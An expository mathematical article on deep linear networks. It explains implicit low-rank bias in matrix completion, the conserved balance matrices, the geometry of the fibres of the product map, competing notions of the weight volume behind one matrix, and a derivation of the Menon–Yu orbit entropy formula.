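# The volume of the weight configurations behind one linear map: entropy and implicit bias in deep linear networks

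## Deep linear networks and the question of which solution training finds

A deep linear network is a neural network whose layers only multiply by matrices. In an ordinary network each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as setting negative entries to zero. Without the nonlinear step the whole network computes a linear map. If it has $N$ layers, each a $d\times d$ matrix, it turns an input vector $x$ into

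$$W_N W_{N-1}\cdots W_1\,x = Xx .$$

Here $N$ is the depth, $d$ is the width, and the product $X$ is the end-to-end matrix. The layers can have other shapes, but square ones keep the formulas short.

Such a network can compute only what a single matrix can, so it has little practical use, but its simplicity makes it a good model for studying neural networks. Researchers have used linear networks this way since about 1990, according to Menon's survey of the mathematics, *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network* (2024). In *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) gave the main reason for studying depth in this setting: if extra layers change the outcome of training, greater expressive power cannot be the cause, because extra layers add none. They do add redundancy, since the network has $Nd^2$ weights while $X$ has only $d^2$ entries.

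The redundancy is easiest to see at width one and depth two, where the weights are two numbers and $X = w_2 w_1$. If $X = 6$, then $(w_1, w_2)$ could be $(2, 3)$, $(1, 6)$, $(-2, -3)$ or $(0.01, 600)$. The possible pairs form a hyperbola, and both of its branches extend to infinity. Matrices allow even more freedom, because replacing $W_1$ by $CW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2C^{-1}$ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix $C$. The set of all weight configurations whose product is a given $X$ is called the fibre of $X$.

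Many results about these networks depend only on the singular values of $X$, written $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d \ge 0$. These are the factors by which $X$ stretches space along its principal directions. For example, a $2\times2$ matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the half-lengths of its axes. The rank of $X$ is the number of nonzero singular values. The $2\times2$ identity matrix has singular values 1 and 1, so its rank is 2. The $2\times2$ matrix with all entries equal to 1 has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is 1 and it flattens the plane onto a line. Low rank is a kind of simplicity, since a $d\times d$ matrix of rank $r$ takes only $2dr - r^2$ numbers to describe.

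### Matrix completion

The standard test problem is matrix completion. Someone knows a few entries of a matrix and wants the rest, as when a film service has some of its viewers' ratings and would like to guess the others. Let $S$ be the set of known positions and $a_{ij}$ the known values. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$E(X) = \tfrac12 \sum_{(i,j)\in S} (X_{ij} - a_{ij})^2 .$$

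Entries outside $S$ do not appear in this formula, so they can take any values, and the loss is still zero as long as the known entries are right. With $m$ known entries, the minimisers therefore form an affine subspace of dimension $d^2 - m$. They all fit the data perfectly, so the loss does not distinguish between them.

Menon's smallest example has $d = 2$ and a 1 in both diagonal positions. The minimisers are

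$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & a \\ b & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with $a$ and $b$ free, which is a plane. Nearly all of these matrices have rank 2. The rank drops to 1 exactly where $ab = 1$, along a hyperbola within the plane.

Recovering the missing entries requires an assumption, usually that the true matrix has low rank. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits the known entries is NP-hard, as *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_{2}$-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) notes, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in polynomial time. A common substitute is to minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. This problem is convex, and solving it recovers a low-rank matrix exactly if enough entries are known and some technical conditions hold.

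### Implicit bias

Gradient descent on a factorised matrix can find low-rank fits without an explicit rank constraint. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) generated a symmetric $50\times50$ matrix of rank 2 and took 300 random linear measurements of it. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, so many matrices fit the measurements. They wrote $X = UU^T$, where $U$ was a full $50\times50$ matrix, which allowed $X$ to have any rank, and ran gradient descent on $U$. With small steps and starting weights near zero, the result was close to the original matrix. They conjectured that in the limit of tiny starting weights and tiny steps, the method finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, and they proved this for the case where the measurement matrices commute.

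This is a case of implicit bias, the tendency of training to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, with no explicit penalty in the loss. Later results contradicted the nuclear-norm account of it. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) completed random $100\times100$ matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 with networks of depth 2, 3 and 4. When few entries were known, depths 3 and 4 recovered the matrix much better than depth 2, and the solutions had a larger nuclear norm than the minimum but a lower effective rank (a smoothed count of the singular values that matter). The paper traces the effect to large singular values growing faster than small ones during training. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) contains a sharper counterexample, a set of completion problems in which, with probability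 at least one half over the random start, every norm of $X$ grows towards infinity while the rank falls towards its minimum.

In *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, Cohen, Menon and Veraszto (2022) trained networks on only the diagonal of a $20\times20$ matrix. Networks of depth 3 already showed a strong bias towards low rank, even though the completion could have any rank from 1 to 20. In the $2\times2$ problem above, runs from random starts approach the curve $ab = 1$ and cluster around the all-ones matrix. Menon listed a proof of this convergence as an open problem, and Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, have since proved it for a family of starting weights.

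Training does not always lead to a low-rank solution. Gunasekar and colleagues observed that the step size and the starting weights affect where gradient descent ends, and Shin and Yun describe depth-2 networks that fail to reach low rank if they were first trained on fewer entries.

### What training conserves

The theory mostly replaces gradient descent by gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps. Each weight then moves downhill on the loss at a speed equal to the slope. Write $E'(X)$ for the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial E/\partial X_{ij}$, and a dot for the rate of change in time. By the chain rule, layer $p$ obeys

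$$\dot W_p = -(W_N\cdots W_{p+1})^T\,E'(X)\,(W_{p-1}\cdots W_1)^T .$$

Multiply this on the right by $W_p^T$:

$$\dot W_p W_p^T = -(W_N\cdots W_{p+1})^T\,E'(X)\,(W_p\cdots W_1)^T .$$

Then take the equation for layer $p+1$ and multiply it on the left by $W_{p+1}^T$. The right-hand side comes out exactly the same, so $W_{p+1}^T\dot W_{p+1} = \dot W_p W_p^T$. Adding the transpose to each side turns both into time derivatives of products, and

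$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_{p+1}^T W_{p+1} - W_p W_p^T\right) = 0 .$$

So $N-1$ symmetric matrices, one for each pair of neighbouring layers, stay constant throughout training. The argument doesn't depend on the form of $E$, so it holds for any smooth loss. These matrices are conserved because we can insert $C$ and $C^{-1}$ between layers without changing the overall map. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives a more general version as a Noether-type conservation law, in which a symmetry produces a conserved quantity.

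In the scalar example, the conserved quantity is $w_2^2 - w_1^2$. If training starts at $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = \sqrt5$ with a target product of 6, the difference of squares stays at 5, so the weights have to stop at $(2, 3)$. Training from that start cannot reach any other point on the hyperbola, although every point on it has zero loss.

Weights are balanced when all the conserved matrices are zero:

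$$W_{p+1}^T W_{p+1} = W_p W_p^T, \qquad p = 1,\dots,N-1 .$$

For a scalar product of 6, this leaves only $(\sqrt6,\sqrt6)$ and $(-\sqrt6,-\sqrt6)$. These are the points of the hyperbola nearest the origin, with a sum of squares of 12, compared with 13 at $(2,3)$ and 37 at $(1,6)$. Balanced weights also have the smallest sum of squares in their fibre when the layers are matrices. Each layer then has the form $W_p = Q_p \Lambda Q_{p-1}^T$, where the $Q$'s are orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_i^{1/N}$. All layers have the same singular values, and the output directions of one layer line up with the input directions of the next.

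That alignment simplifies the motion of $X$. In general the velocity of $X$ depends on partial products such as $W_N\cdots W_{p+1}$, and $X$ alone does not determine them. For balanced weights the $Q$'s between layers cancel, and the product $(W_N\cdots W_{p+1})(W_N\cdots W_{p+1})^T$ becomes the fractional power $(XX^T)^{(N-p)/N}$. The result, due to Arora, Cohen and Hazan, is an equation in $X$ only:

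$$\dot X = -\sum_{p=1}^{N} (XX^T)^{\frac{N-p}{N}}\,E'(X)\,(X^TX)^{\frac{p-1}{N}} .$$

At $N = 1$ the equation reduces to ordinary gradient flow, $\dot X = -E'(X)$. At width one it becomes $\dot x = -N|x|^{2-2/N}E'(x)$, so at depth 2 or more $x$ moves slowly near zero, however steep the loss is. Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025) recount in *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network* that $X$ always converges to some limit for losses like the completion loss, but they had no method for identifying that limit.

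It is not entirely clear how much real training the equation covers. A random start is balanced with probability zero, but small starts come close because the conserved matrices are quadratic in the weights, so shrinking the weights by a factor of 1,000 shrinks the imbalance by a factor of a million. Finite steps disturb the conservation law only at second order in the step size, according to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), and can increase or decrease the imbalance. A penalty on the squared weights drives the imbalance to zero from any start. In *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) found that the motion of $X$ still closes under a relaxed condition in which each conserved matrix is a multiple of the identity. Menon, who has built much of the theory on balanced weights, still calls their importance in practice somewhat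 mysterious.

### Counting weight configurations

Ludwig Boltzmann distinguished the macrostate of a gas, such as its pressure and temperature, from its microstates, the many detailed arrangements of molecules that can produce it. The entropy of a macrostate is $S = \log(\#)$, the logarithm of the number of its microstates. If the total of two fair dice is the macrostate, a 7 has six microstates and a 2 has only one, so 7 comes up six times as often.

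*An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network* (Menon and Yu, 2025) treats the end-to-end matrix $X$ as a macrostate and the balanced weight configurations in its fibre as microstates. For full-rank $X$, rotating the hidden layers of one balanced configuration produces all the others, and together they form a bounded set called the balanced orbit. The orbit generally contains infinitely many points, so Menon and Yu measure its volume instead of counting them. The logarithm of this volume is the orbit entropy $S(X)$, for which they found an exact formula in the singular values of $X$. They conjecture that this entropy explains implicit bias. They consider training with a little noise, whose strength is set by an inverse temperature $\beta$ (larger $\beta$ means less noise), and define the free energy $F = E - S/\beta$, where $E$ is the loss. When many matrices share the lowest loss, the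 entropy term can favour some over others. The conjecture is that as the noise vanishes, minimizing the free energy selects the solutions that gradient descent reaches.

The number of weight configurations behind $X$ does not by itself determine whether training will reach $X$. The dice argument works because every configuration of the dice is equally likely, but gradient flow does not guarantee this for weight configurations. Under the closed equation, two balanced starts with the same $X$ send $X$ along the same path, regardless of how many other configurations share that $X$. If volume matters, it has to enter some other way, for instance through the random draw of the starting weights or through noise that keeps the weights moving.

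There is a further difficulty, which is that "the volume behind $X$" has no single meaning. At least four quantities are in use.

| Name | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Orbit entropy | Logarithm of the volume of the balanced weights that give $X$ |
| End-to-end volume | Volume in the space of matrices $X$, in the metric that makes balanced training steepest descent |
| Gaussian-weighted volume | Probability density with which independent Gaussian weights multiply to $X$ |
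| Near-solution volume | Volume of the weights whose loss is below a small threshold |

Orbit entropy and Gaussian weights give different results even for two scalar weights. The balanced orbit of any nonzero $X$ is a pair of points, so orbit entropy is the same for every nonzero $X$. With Gaussian weights, products near zero are more likely, and their density diverges at $X = 0$. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, took the limit of an ever wider Gaussian, which evenly covers the whole infinite hyperbola of weights with product $X$. After they divided out the common infinite factor, small products were no longer favoured.

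The disagreement is worse for matrices. Portilheiro and colleagues repeated the calculation for a product of two square matrices and still found a preference for matrices whose smaller singular values are close to zero. Chen and colleagues instead used the orbit entropy, with a class of convex losses that depend only on the singular values. They found that the free energy is lowest when all the singular values are equal and positive, so the matrix has full rank.

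## All the weight configurations that give one matrix, and how to measure them

Suppose first that $X$ is invertible. Pick any invertible matrices for the layers $W_1,\dots,W_{N-1}$. The last layer then has to be

$$W_N = X\,(W_{N-1}\cdots W_1)^{-1},$$

and there is no other condition. Every point of the fibre arises in this way, because a product of square matrices is invertible only if each factor is. The fibre therefore has dimension $(N-1)d^2$, out of $Nd^2$ weights in total. With three layers of width 100, that is 20,000 out of 30,000.

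The same set can be described by its symmetries. Inserting $A_p^{-1}A_p$ between layers $p$ and $p+1$, for each $p$, replaces every layer $W_p$ by $A_pW_pA_{p-1}^{-1}$, where $A_0$ and $A_N$ are the identity, and does not change the product. *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (Lindsey and Menon, 2025) shows that these transformations take one balanced point to every other point of the fibre. The last layer of the target configuration determines $A_{N-1}$, the layer before that determines $A_{N-2}$, and so on. Different choices of the $A$'s give different points, so the fibre is a copy of $GL(d)^{N-1}$, where $GL(d)$ is the group of invertible $d\times d$ matrices.

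This group has two connected components, the matrices with positive determinant and those with negative determinant, and any continuous path between them passes through determinant zero. The fibre of an invertible $X$ therefore has $2^{N-1}$ connected components, which agrees with a more general theorem in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019). For two scalar weights, the components are the two branches of the hyperbola.

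The volume of the fibre is infinite. On the hyperbola $w_2w_1 = x$, the stretch between $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 = R$ has length at least $R-1$, and $R$ can be arbitrarily large. For matrices, projecting the fibre onto the first $N-1$ layers cannot increase its volume, and the projection covers almost all of a space of dimension $(N-1)d^2$, which has infinite volume.

Cutting the fibre off at a large radius gives a finite number, but it is not useful because it barely depends on $x$. The part of the hyperbola within distance $R$ of the origin has length about $4R - 3.4\sqrt{x}$. At $R = 100$, the length is 397 for $x = 1$ and 392 for $x = 6$, and the ratio of the two tends to 1 as $R$ grows.

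### Matrices of lower rank

As $x$ shrinks to zero, the hyperbola bends more sharply, and at $x = 0$ it becomes the two coordinate axes. The origin, where they cross, is a singular point because the set has no single tangent line there. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, in *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, divide such a fibre into smooth parts, called strata, according to the ranks of the layers and of their partial products. The strata can have different dimensions. For example, if $W_1$ is a row of two numbers and $W_2$ is a single number, the fibre of the zero row is a plane and a line that cross at the origin. In their largest example, the product of a $5\times6$ matrix and a $6\times4$ matrix has rank 1, and its fibre has 17 strata, with dimensions from 11 to 35, in a weight space of dimension 54.

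Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, determine the codimension of the fibre (the dimension of the weight space minus that of the fibre) and the number of its largest irreducible components, for any layer sizes and any rank. Irreducible components are the parts that polynomial equations cannot split further. For example, the pairs of $2\times2$ matrices with $W_2W_1 = 0$ form three components. One has $W_1 = 0$ and another has $W_2 = 0$, both with codimension 4. In the third, both matrices are singular. It has codimension 3, so it is the largest.

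Their general method reduces every case to a product of zero. If $X$ has rank $d-k$, its fibre has the same number of pieces as the fibre of the zero matrix in a network of width $k$. The layers of that smaller network must between them remove all $k$ dimensions of the input. Say that layer $j$ removes $e_j$ of them, with $e_1+\dots+e_N = k$. For equal widths, a formula in Tian (2026), *Small-ball asymptotics of Gaussian matrix products*, gives the codimension of the corresponding stratum in the smaller network as

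$$\tfrac12\Big(k^2 + \sum_j e_j^2\Big).$$

The largest pieces spread the removed dimensions as evenly as possible across the layers. For two $2\times2$ layers, $e = (1,1)$ gives codimension 3 and $e = (2,0)$ gives codimension 4, as above. When the network has at least $k$ layers, no layer needs to remove more than one dimension. The largest pieces then have codimension $k(k+1)/2$, and there are $\binom{N}{k}$ of them, one for each choice of the $k$ layers that remove a dimension.

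In the full network, assuming $N \ge k$, the fibre of a matrix of rank $d-k$ has $k(k-1)/2$ more dimensions than the fibre of an invertible matrix. At rank $d-1$ the fibre has no extra dimensions, but it splits into $N$ pieces of the largest dimension. At rank $d-2$ it has one extra dimension.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi were surprised that neither the codimension nor the number of largest pieces depends on the order of the layer sizes. When the product is zero, widths 2, 2, 3 and widths 2, 3, 2 both give codimension 4 and two largest pieces, although only the first network has a third, smaller piece. They also warn that counting pieces takes care when the weights are real, because one algebraic piece can be disconnected. With square layers, the fibre of an invertible $X$ is a single algebraic piece with $2^{N-1}$ disconnected parts, but Trager and colleagues prove that the fibre is always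 connected when $X$ has less than full rank.

### Getting a finite number

One way to avoid the infinite volume is to keep only the balanced weights. For invertible $X$, these form the balanced orbit, a bounded set of dimension $(N-1)d(d-1)/2$, so its volume is finite. For two $2\times2$ layers, the balanced orbit is a set of closed curves inside the four-dimensional fibre.

Another remedy keeps the whole fibre but uses a Gaussian density to give distant points less weight. Gaussian-weighted volume here means the probability density of the product $X$. This differs from the integral of the Gaussian weight along the fibre because neighbouring fibres are not evenly spaced. Near the point $(w_1,w_2)$, the hyperbolas for products $x$ and $x+\delta$ lie about $\delta/\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$ apart, so the density gives more weight to the part of the fibre near the origin. On the two axes that make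 up the fibre of $x=0$, the integral of the Gaussian weight alone is finite. Including the spacing makes the integral diverge at the origin like $\int dr/r$, so the density of the product is infinite at zero.

Near-solution volume replaces the fibre with a band around it, which has the full dimension $Nd^2$. The volume is finite only if the band is also restricted to a bounded region or weighted by a Gaussian. For example, the band between the hyperbolas for $x-\delta$ and $x+\delta$ has area $2\delta\log R$ between $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 = R$, which grows without limit as $R$ increases. In matrix completion, the band surrounds the fibres of all the matrices that fit the data, so its total volume is a property of the training problem and not of one $X$.

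These three quantities measure sets of weights, whereas the end-to-end volume measures sets of matrices and is zero for a single $X$. Menon and Yu connect this volume to balanced weights by proving that, in the metric behind it, a small change in $X$ is as long as the shortest balanced change of weights that produces it. With two scalar weights and $x>0$, the balanced points are $\pm(\sqrt x,\sqrt x)$, and changing $x$ by $dx$ moves each of them a distance $dx/\sqrt{2x}$. The interval from 0 to 1 therefore has length 1.41 and the interval from 1 to 2 has length 0.59, even though the balanced orbit is a pair of points for every $x$ in both intervals.

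The orbit volume measures volume along a fibre, and the end-to-end volume measures it across fibres. Multiplying them gives the volume of the balanced weights whose product lies in a small region of matrices.

### The case for balanced weights

Gradient flow conserves balance, so training that starts from balanced weights never reaches the unbalanced configurations in the fibre. It would be odd to count those configurations for such training.

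Balanced weights are also special within the fibre. Start at any configuration with product $X$ and move along the fibre by taking $A_p = e^{ta_p}$ with $a_p$ symmetric. In the scalar case the sum of squares becomes $w_1^2e^{2t} + w_2^2e^{-2t}$. This is a convex function of $t$, with its minimum where the two terms are equal. For matrices, write $G_p = W_{p+1}^TW_{p+1} - W_pW_p^T$ for the conserved matrices. Half the sum of squares then changes at the rate

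$$-\sum_{p=1}^{N-1}\operatorname{Tr}(G_p a_p)$$

at $t = 0$. The rate is zero for every choice of the $a_p$ only if every $G_p$ is zero, so the stationary points are exactly the balanced ones. To conclude that they are minima, Lindsey and Menon use the Kempf–Ness theorem from geometric invariant theory, a branch of algebraic geometry. It implies that every stationary point is a global minimum and that the minima form a single orbit under rotations. Control theorists had already used this theorem to choose economical descriptions of linear systems with a given input–output behaviour.

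A penalty $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\sum_p\|W_p\|^2$ drives the weights toward balance. It adds $-\kappa W_p$ to the velocity of each layer. The loss leaves $G_p$ unchanged, and $G_p$ is quadratic in the weights, so $\dot G_p = -2\kappa G_p$ and the imbalance decays as $e^{-2\kappa t}$. Any local minimum of the penalised loss is therefore balanced, as *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) also states.

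Lindsey and Menon propose, as a heuristic, treating training as two processes, a fast one that balances the weights and a slow one that reduces the loss. Whether balancing is the fast process depends on $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 10^{-4}$, reducing the imbalance a thousandfold takes about 34,500 units of time, or 345,000 steps at a step size of 0.1, and the loss may settle long before that.

They also connect the balanced orbit to Gaussian weighting. If Gaussian weights are conditioned on the product $X$ and their variance shrinks to zero, they concentrate on the points of the fibre nearest the origin, and in the limit they are spread evenly over the balanced orbit. This supports using the balanced orbit to describe where the weights are for a given $X$. It does not justify comparing different matrices by orbit volume, because the Gaussian also penalises each matrix according to the smallest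 sum of squared weights that can produce it. That minimum is $N\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/N}$, which at depth 2 is twice the nuclear norm.

### Weights that are not balanced

The main objection is that ordinary random starting weights are not exactly balanced. Balance imposes $(N-1)d(d+1)/2$ equations, or 10,100 for three layers of width 100. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) calls balanced initialisation a critical assumption of the earlier work on low-rank bias. *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020) recounts that researchers have introduced weaker notions, such as approximate balancedness, to study gradient descent.

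Without a penalty, gradient flow from an unbalanced start conserves $G_1,\dots,G_{N-1}$. The natural entropy for such a run would be the logarithm of the volume of the part of the fibre with the same values of these matrices. Menon and Yu define this quantity, but nobody has a formula for it. Their calculation for balanced weights requires that rotations reach every point of the set. Rotating hidden layer $p$ by $Q_p$ turns $G_p$ into $Q_pG_pQ_p^T$, which leaves $G_p$ unchanged if it is zero but generally changes it otherwise. For two $2\times2$ layers and a $G_1$ with two different eigenvalues, the part of the fibre with that value of $G_1$ is typically a curve, but only four orthogonal matrices leave $G_1$ unchanged, so rotations cannot trace out the curve. Menon adds that the singularities of the unbalanced level sets are not fully understood either.

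Small starting weights are nearly balanced, but the scalar case suggests that treating them as balanced is accurate only for large singular values. If $w_2^2 - w_1^2 = g$ and $w_2w_1 = x$, then $x$ moves at a speed equal to the slope of the loss times $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = \sqrt{g^2+4x^2}$. For balanced weights ($g = 0$), this factor is $2|x|$. With $g = 0.01$, the difference is negligible at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.001$ the unbalanced product moves about five times as fast. An explanation of low-rank bias has to deal with singular values close to zero, where the balanced approximation is least accurate.

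### Metrics and dimensions

A volume also depends on how we measure distance between weights. Menon and Yu use ordinary Euclidean distance. They find that the volume of the balanced orbit equals the volume of the group of rotations, which is the same for every $X$, times a factor that depends on the singular values of $X$. This factor appears because turning a hidden layer by one degree moves large weights further than small ones. If we measured the rotations by their angles instead, the factor would disappear and all invertible matrices would have the same entropy.

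Work in control theory used a metric of this kind on the group for its balancing flows. Lindsey and Menon argue for the Euclidean metric because it matches how people train networks and gives a natural way to add noise. That is a good reason, but it makes the entropy depend on the training method. Suppose the second of two scalar layers has a step size four times that of the first. Gradient flow then conserves $w_2^2/4 - w_1^2$, and the "balanced" points $(w_1, w_2)$ with product 6 move from $\pm(2.45, 2.45)$ to $\pm(1.73, 3.46)$.

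Changing the units of the weights does not affect which set has the larger volume, as long as all the sets have the same dimension. If every weight becomes ten times larger, an $m$-dimensional volume grows by a factor of $10^m$, and its logarithm shifts by the same constant for every $X$. When the dimensions differ, the shifts also differ, so a change of units can change which volume is numerically larger.

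The dimensions change with the rank of $X$. Menon notes that at rank $r$, sets of $r$ perpendicular unit vectors replace full rotations in describing the balanced orbit. Together with the results on the fibre, this gives the following dimensions for three layers of width 3, where the weight space has dimension 27.

| Rank of $X$ | Dimension of the fibre | Number of largest algebraic pieces | Dimension of the balanced orbit |
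|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 21 | 1 | 0 |

As the rank falls, the fibre's dimension increases but the balanced orbit's decreases. If two singular values of an invertible $X$ shrink to zero, its six-dimensional balanced orbit collapses onto a four-dimensional one. The orbit's six-dimensional volume therefore tends to zero, so low rank looks rare by that measure.

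A band around the whole fibre gives the opposite impression. Within a bounded region, the volume of weights whose product is within $\delta$ of $X$ shrinks roughly like $\delta$ to the power of the fibre's codimension, with extra logarithms in some cases. The codimension is 9 for an invertible matrix and 6 for the zero matrix, so at $\delta = 0.01$ these factors are $\delta^9 = 10^{-18}$ and $\delta^6 = 10^{-12}$. Both bands have dimension 27, so their volumes can be compared, but the result depends on $\delta$.

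The $2\times2$ completion problem avoids the mismatch because rank-1 and rank-2 matrices have balanced orbits of the same dimension, $N-1$, but the volume still jumps when $\sigma_2$ reaches zero. At depth 2, the orbit of a rank-2 matrix consists of two closed curves, one from rotations of the hidden layer and one from reflections. These curves coincide at $\sigma_2=0$, so the length of the rank-1 orbit is half the limit of the rank-2 orbits' total length.

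## The entropy formula for balanced weight configurations

The two closed curves behind an invertible $2\times2$ matrix at depth 2 are circles, and a short calculation gives their length. Suppose $X$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Its balanced configurations are $W_1 = Q\Lambda$ and $W_2 = \Lambda Q^T$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries $\sqrt{\sigma_1}$ and $\sqrt{\sigma_2}$ and $Q$ is any rotation or reflection. For a rotation through the angle $\theta$,

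$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{\sigma_1}\cos\theta & -\sqrt{\sigma_2}\sin\theta \\ \sqrt{\sigma_1}\sin\theta & \sqrt{\sigma_2}\cos\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = W_1^T .$$

Differentiate with respect to $\theta$ and add up the squares of the entries. Each layer contributes $\sigma_1+\sigma_2$, so the weights move at the constant speed $\sqrt{2(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}$ per radian, and a full turn has length $2\pi\sqrt{2(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}$. The reflections trace out another circle of the same size. The total length is therefore

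$$4\sqrt2\,\pi\,\sqrt{\sigma_1+\sigma_2},$$

which is $8\pi \approx 25.1$ for the identity matrix. A matrix that is not diagonal has the same orbit length as the diagonal matrix with its singular values. To get from one to the other, we multiply the last layer on the left and the first layer on the right by fixed orthogonal matrices, which does not change distances between weights.

In this smallest case, the orbit entropy depends only on the nuclear norm of $X$, $\sigma_1+\sigma_2$, and increases with it. Therefore, among invertible fits, the one with the smallest nuclear norm has the least orbit entropy. Gunasekar and colleagues expected gradient descent to find this fit.

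Menon and Yu proved a formula for every depth and width. If $X$ is invertible and its singular values are distinct, then

$$S(X) = (N-1)\log c_d + \frac12\sum_{1\le i<j\le d}\log\frac{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_i^{2/N}-\sigma_j^{2/N}},$$

where $c_d$ is the volume of the group of $d\times d$ orthogonal matrices. With $N = d = 2$, the only fraction is $(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)/(\sigma_1-\sigma_2) = \sigma_1+\sigma_2$, so the formula agrees with the two circles if $c_2 = 4\sqrt2\,\pi$.

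### The orbit as a stretched group of rotations

Write the singular value decomposition of $X$ as $Q_N\Sigma Q_0^T$, where $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix of singular values, and let $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^{1/N}$ be the diagonal entries of $\Lambda = \Sigma^{1/N}$. Recall that balanced layers have the form

$$W_p = Q_p\Lambda Q_{p-1}^T, \qquad p = 1,\dots,N .$$

The choice of $X$ fixes $Q_0$ and $Q_N$, but the hidden matrices $Q_1,\dots,Q_{N-1}$ are free.

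To compute a volume from this description, we need to know that each balanced configuration comes from exactly one choice of the hidden matrices. *On the Entropy Formula for Real, Complex, and Quaternionic Deep Linear Networks* (Contreras, Nahas and Kotwal, 2026) gives a short proof. The first layer is $W_1 = Q_1\Lambda Q_0^T$, and $\Lambda Q_0^T$ is known and invertible, so $W_1$ determines $Q_1$. Once $Q_1$ is known, $W_2$ determines $Q_2$ in the same way, and so on up the network.

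Conversely, take any balanced configuration. Decompose its first layer as $W_1 = Q_1\Lambda Q_0^T$ and define $Q_2 = W_2Q_1\Lambda^{-1}$. The balance condition $W_2^TW_2 = W_1W_1^T = Q_1\Lambda^2Q_1^T$ gives

$$Q_2^TQ_2 = \Lambda^{-1}Q_1^T\,(Q_1\Lambda^2Q_1^T)\,Q_1\Lambda^{-1} = I,$$

so $Q_2$ is orthogonal and $W_2 = Q_2\Lambda Q_1^T$. Repeating this step puts every layer in the required form. The outer matrices found this way may differ from the chosen $Q_0$ and $Q_N$, but only in the signs of their columns, and changing the same signs in the hidden matrices removes the difference.

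The balanced orbit is therefore a copy of a product of $N-1$ orthogonal groups, stretched by an amount that depends on the singular values. The stretching is the same at every point because hidden rotations map the orbit to itself and preserve distances. We can therefore compute it at a single point, where $X = \Sigma$ and every layer equals $\Lambda$.

### One tridiagonal matrix for each pair of singular values

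At that point, we rotate the hidden matrix $Q_p$ slightly in the plane of coordinate axes $k$ and $l$. The direction of this motion is the matrix $\alpha$ with $1/\sqrt2$ in position $(k,l)$, $-1/\sqrt2$ in position $(l,k)$ and zeros elsewhere. Only layers $p$ and $p+1$ involve $Q_p$. Layer $p$ changes at the rate $\alpha\Lambda$ and layer $p+1$ at the rate $-\Lambda\alpha$. The nonzero entries of these rates are as follows.

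| | Position $(k,l)$ | Position $(l,k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha\Lambda$ | $\lambda_l/\sqrt2$ | $-\lambda_k/\sqrt2$ |
| $-\Lambda\alpha$ | $-\lambda_k/\sqrt2$ | $\lambda_l/\sqrt2$ |

The squares of these four entries add up to $\lambda_k^2+\lambda_l^2$, which is the squared speed of the weights.

Rotating $Q_{p+1}$ in the same plane changes layer $p+1$ at the rate $\alpha\Lambda$, whose inner product with the earlier change $-\Lambda\alpha$ is $-\lambda_k\lambda_l$. This is negative because the two rotations partly cancel in the layer they share. If $\lambda_k = \lambda_l$, rotating both hidden matrices together leaves that layer unchanged. All other inner products are zero, since rotations in different planes change different entries and non-adjacent hidden matrices share no layer.

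The inner products for one pair $(k,l)$ therefore fill an $(N-1)\times(N-1)$ matrix with nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. At depth 4 it is

$$H_{kl} = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda_k^2+\lambda_l^2 & -\lambda_k\lambda_l & 0 \\ -\lambda_k\lambda_l & \lambda_k^2+\lambda_l^2 & -\lambda_k\lambda_l \\ 0 & -\lambda_k\lambda_l & \lambda_k^2+\lambda_l^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

There is one such block for each of the $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, and vectors from different blocks are orthogonal. The square root of the determinant of a matrix of inner products is the volume of the parallelepiped that the vectors span, so the stretching factor is the product of $\sqrt{\det H_{kl}}$ over all pairs.

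To find the determinant, write $a = \lambda_k^2$ and $b = \lambda_l^2$, and let $D_n$ be the determinant of the $n\times n$ matrix of this form. Expanding along the first row gives

$$D_n = (a+b)D_{n-1} - ab\,D_{n-2}, \qquad D_0 = 1,\quad D_1 = a+b .$$

The next values are $D_2 = a^2+ab+b^2$ and $D_3 = a^3+a^2b+ab^2+b^3$. The pattern continues, because the sum $a^n + a^{n-1}b + \dots + b^n$ satisfies the same recurrence. This is a geometric sum, so

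$$\det H_{kl} = D_{N-1} = \frac{a^N-b^N}{a-b} = \frac{\sigma_k^2-\sigma_l^2}{\sigma_k^{2/N}-\sigma_l^{2/N}} .$$

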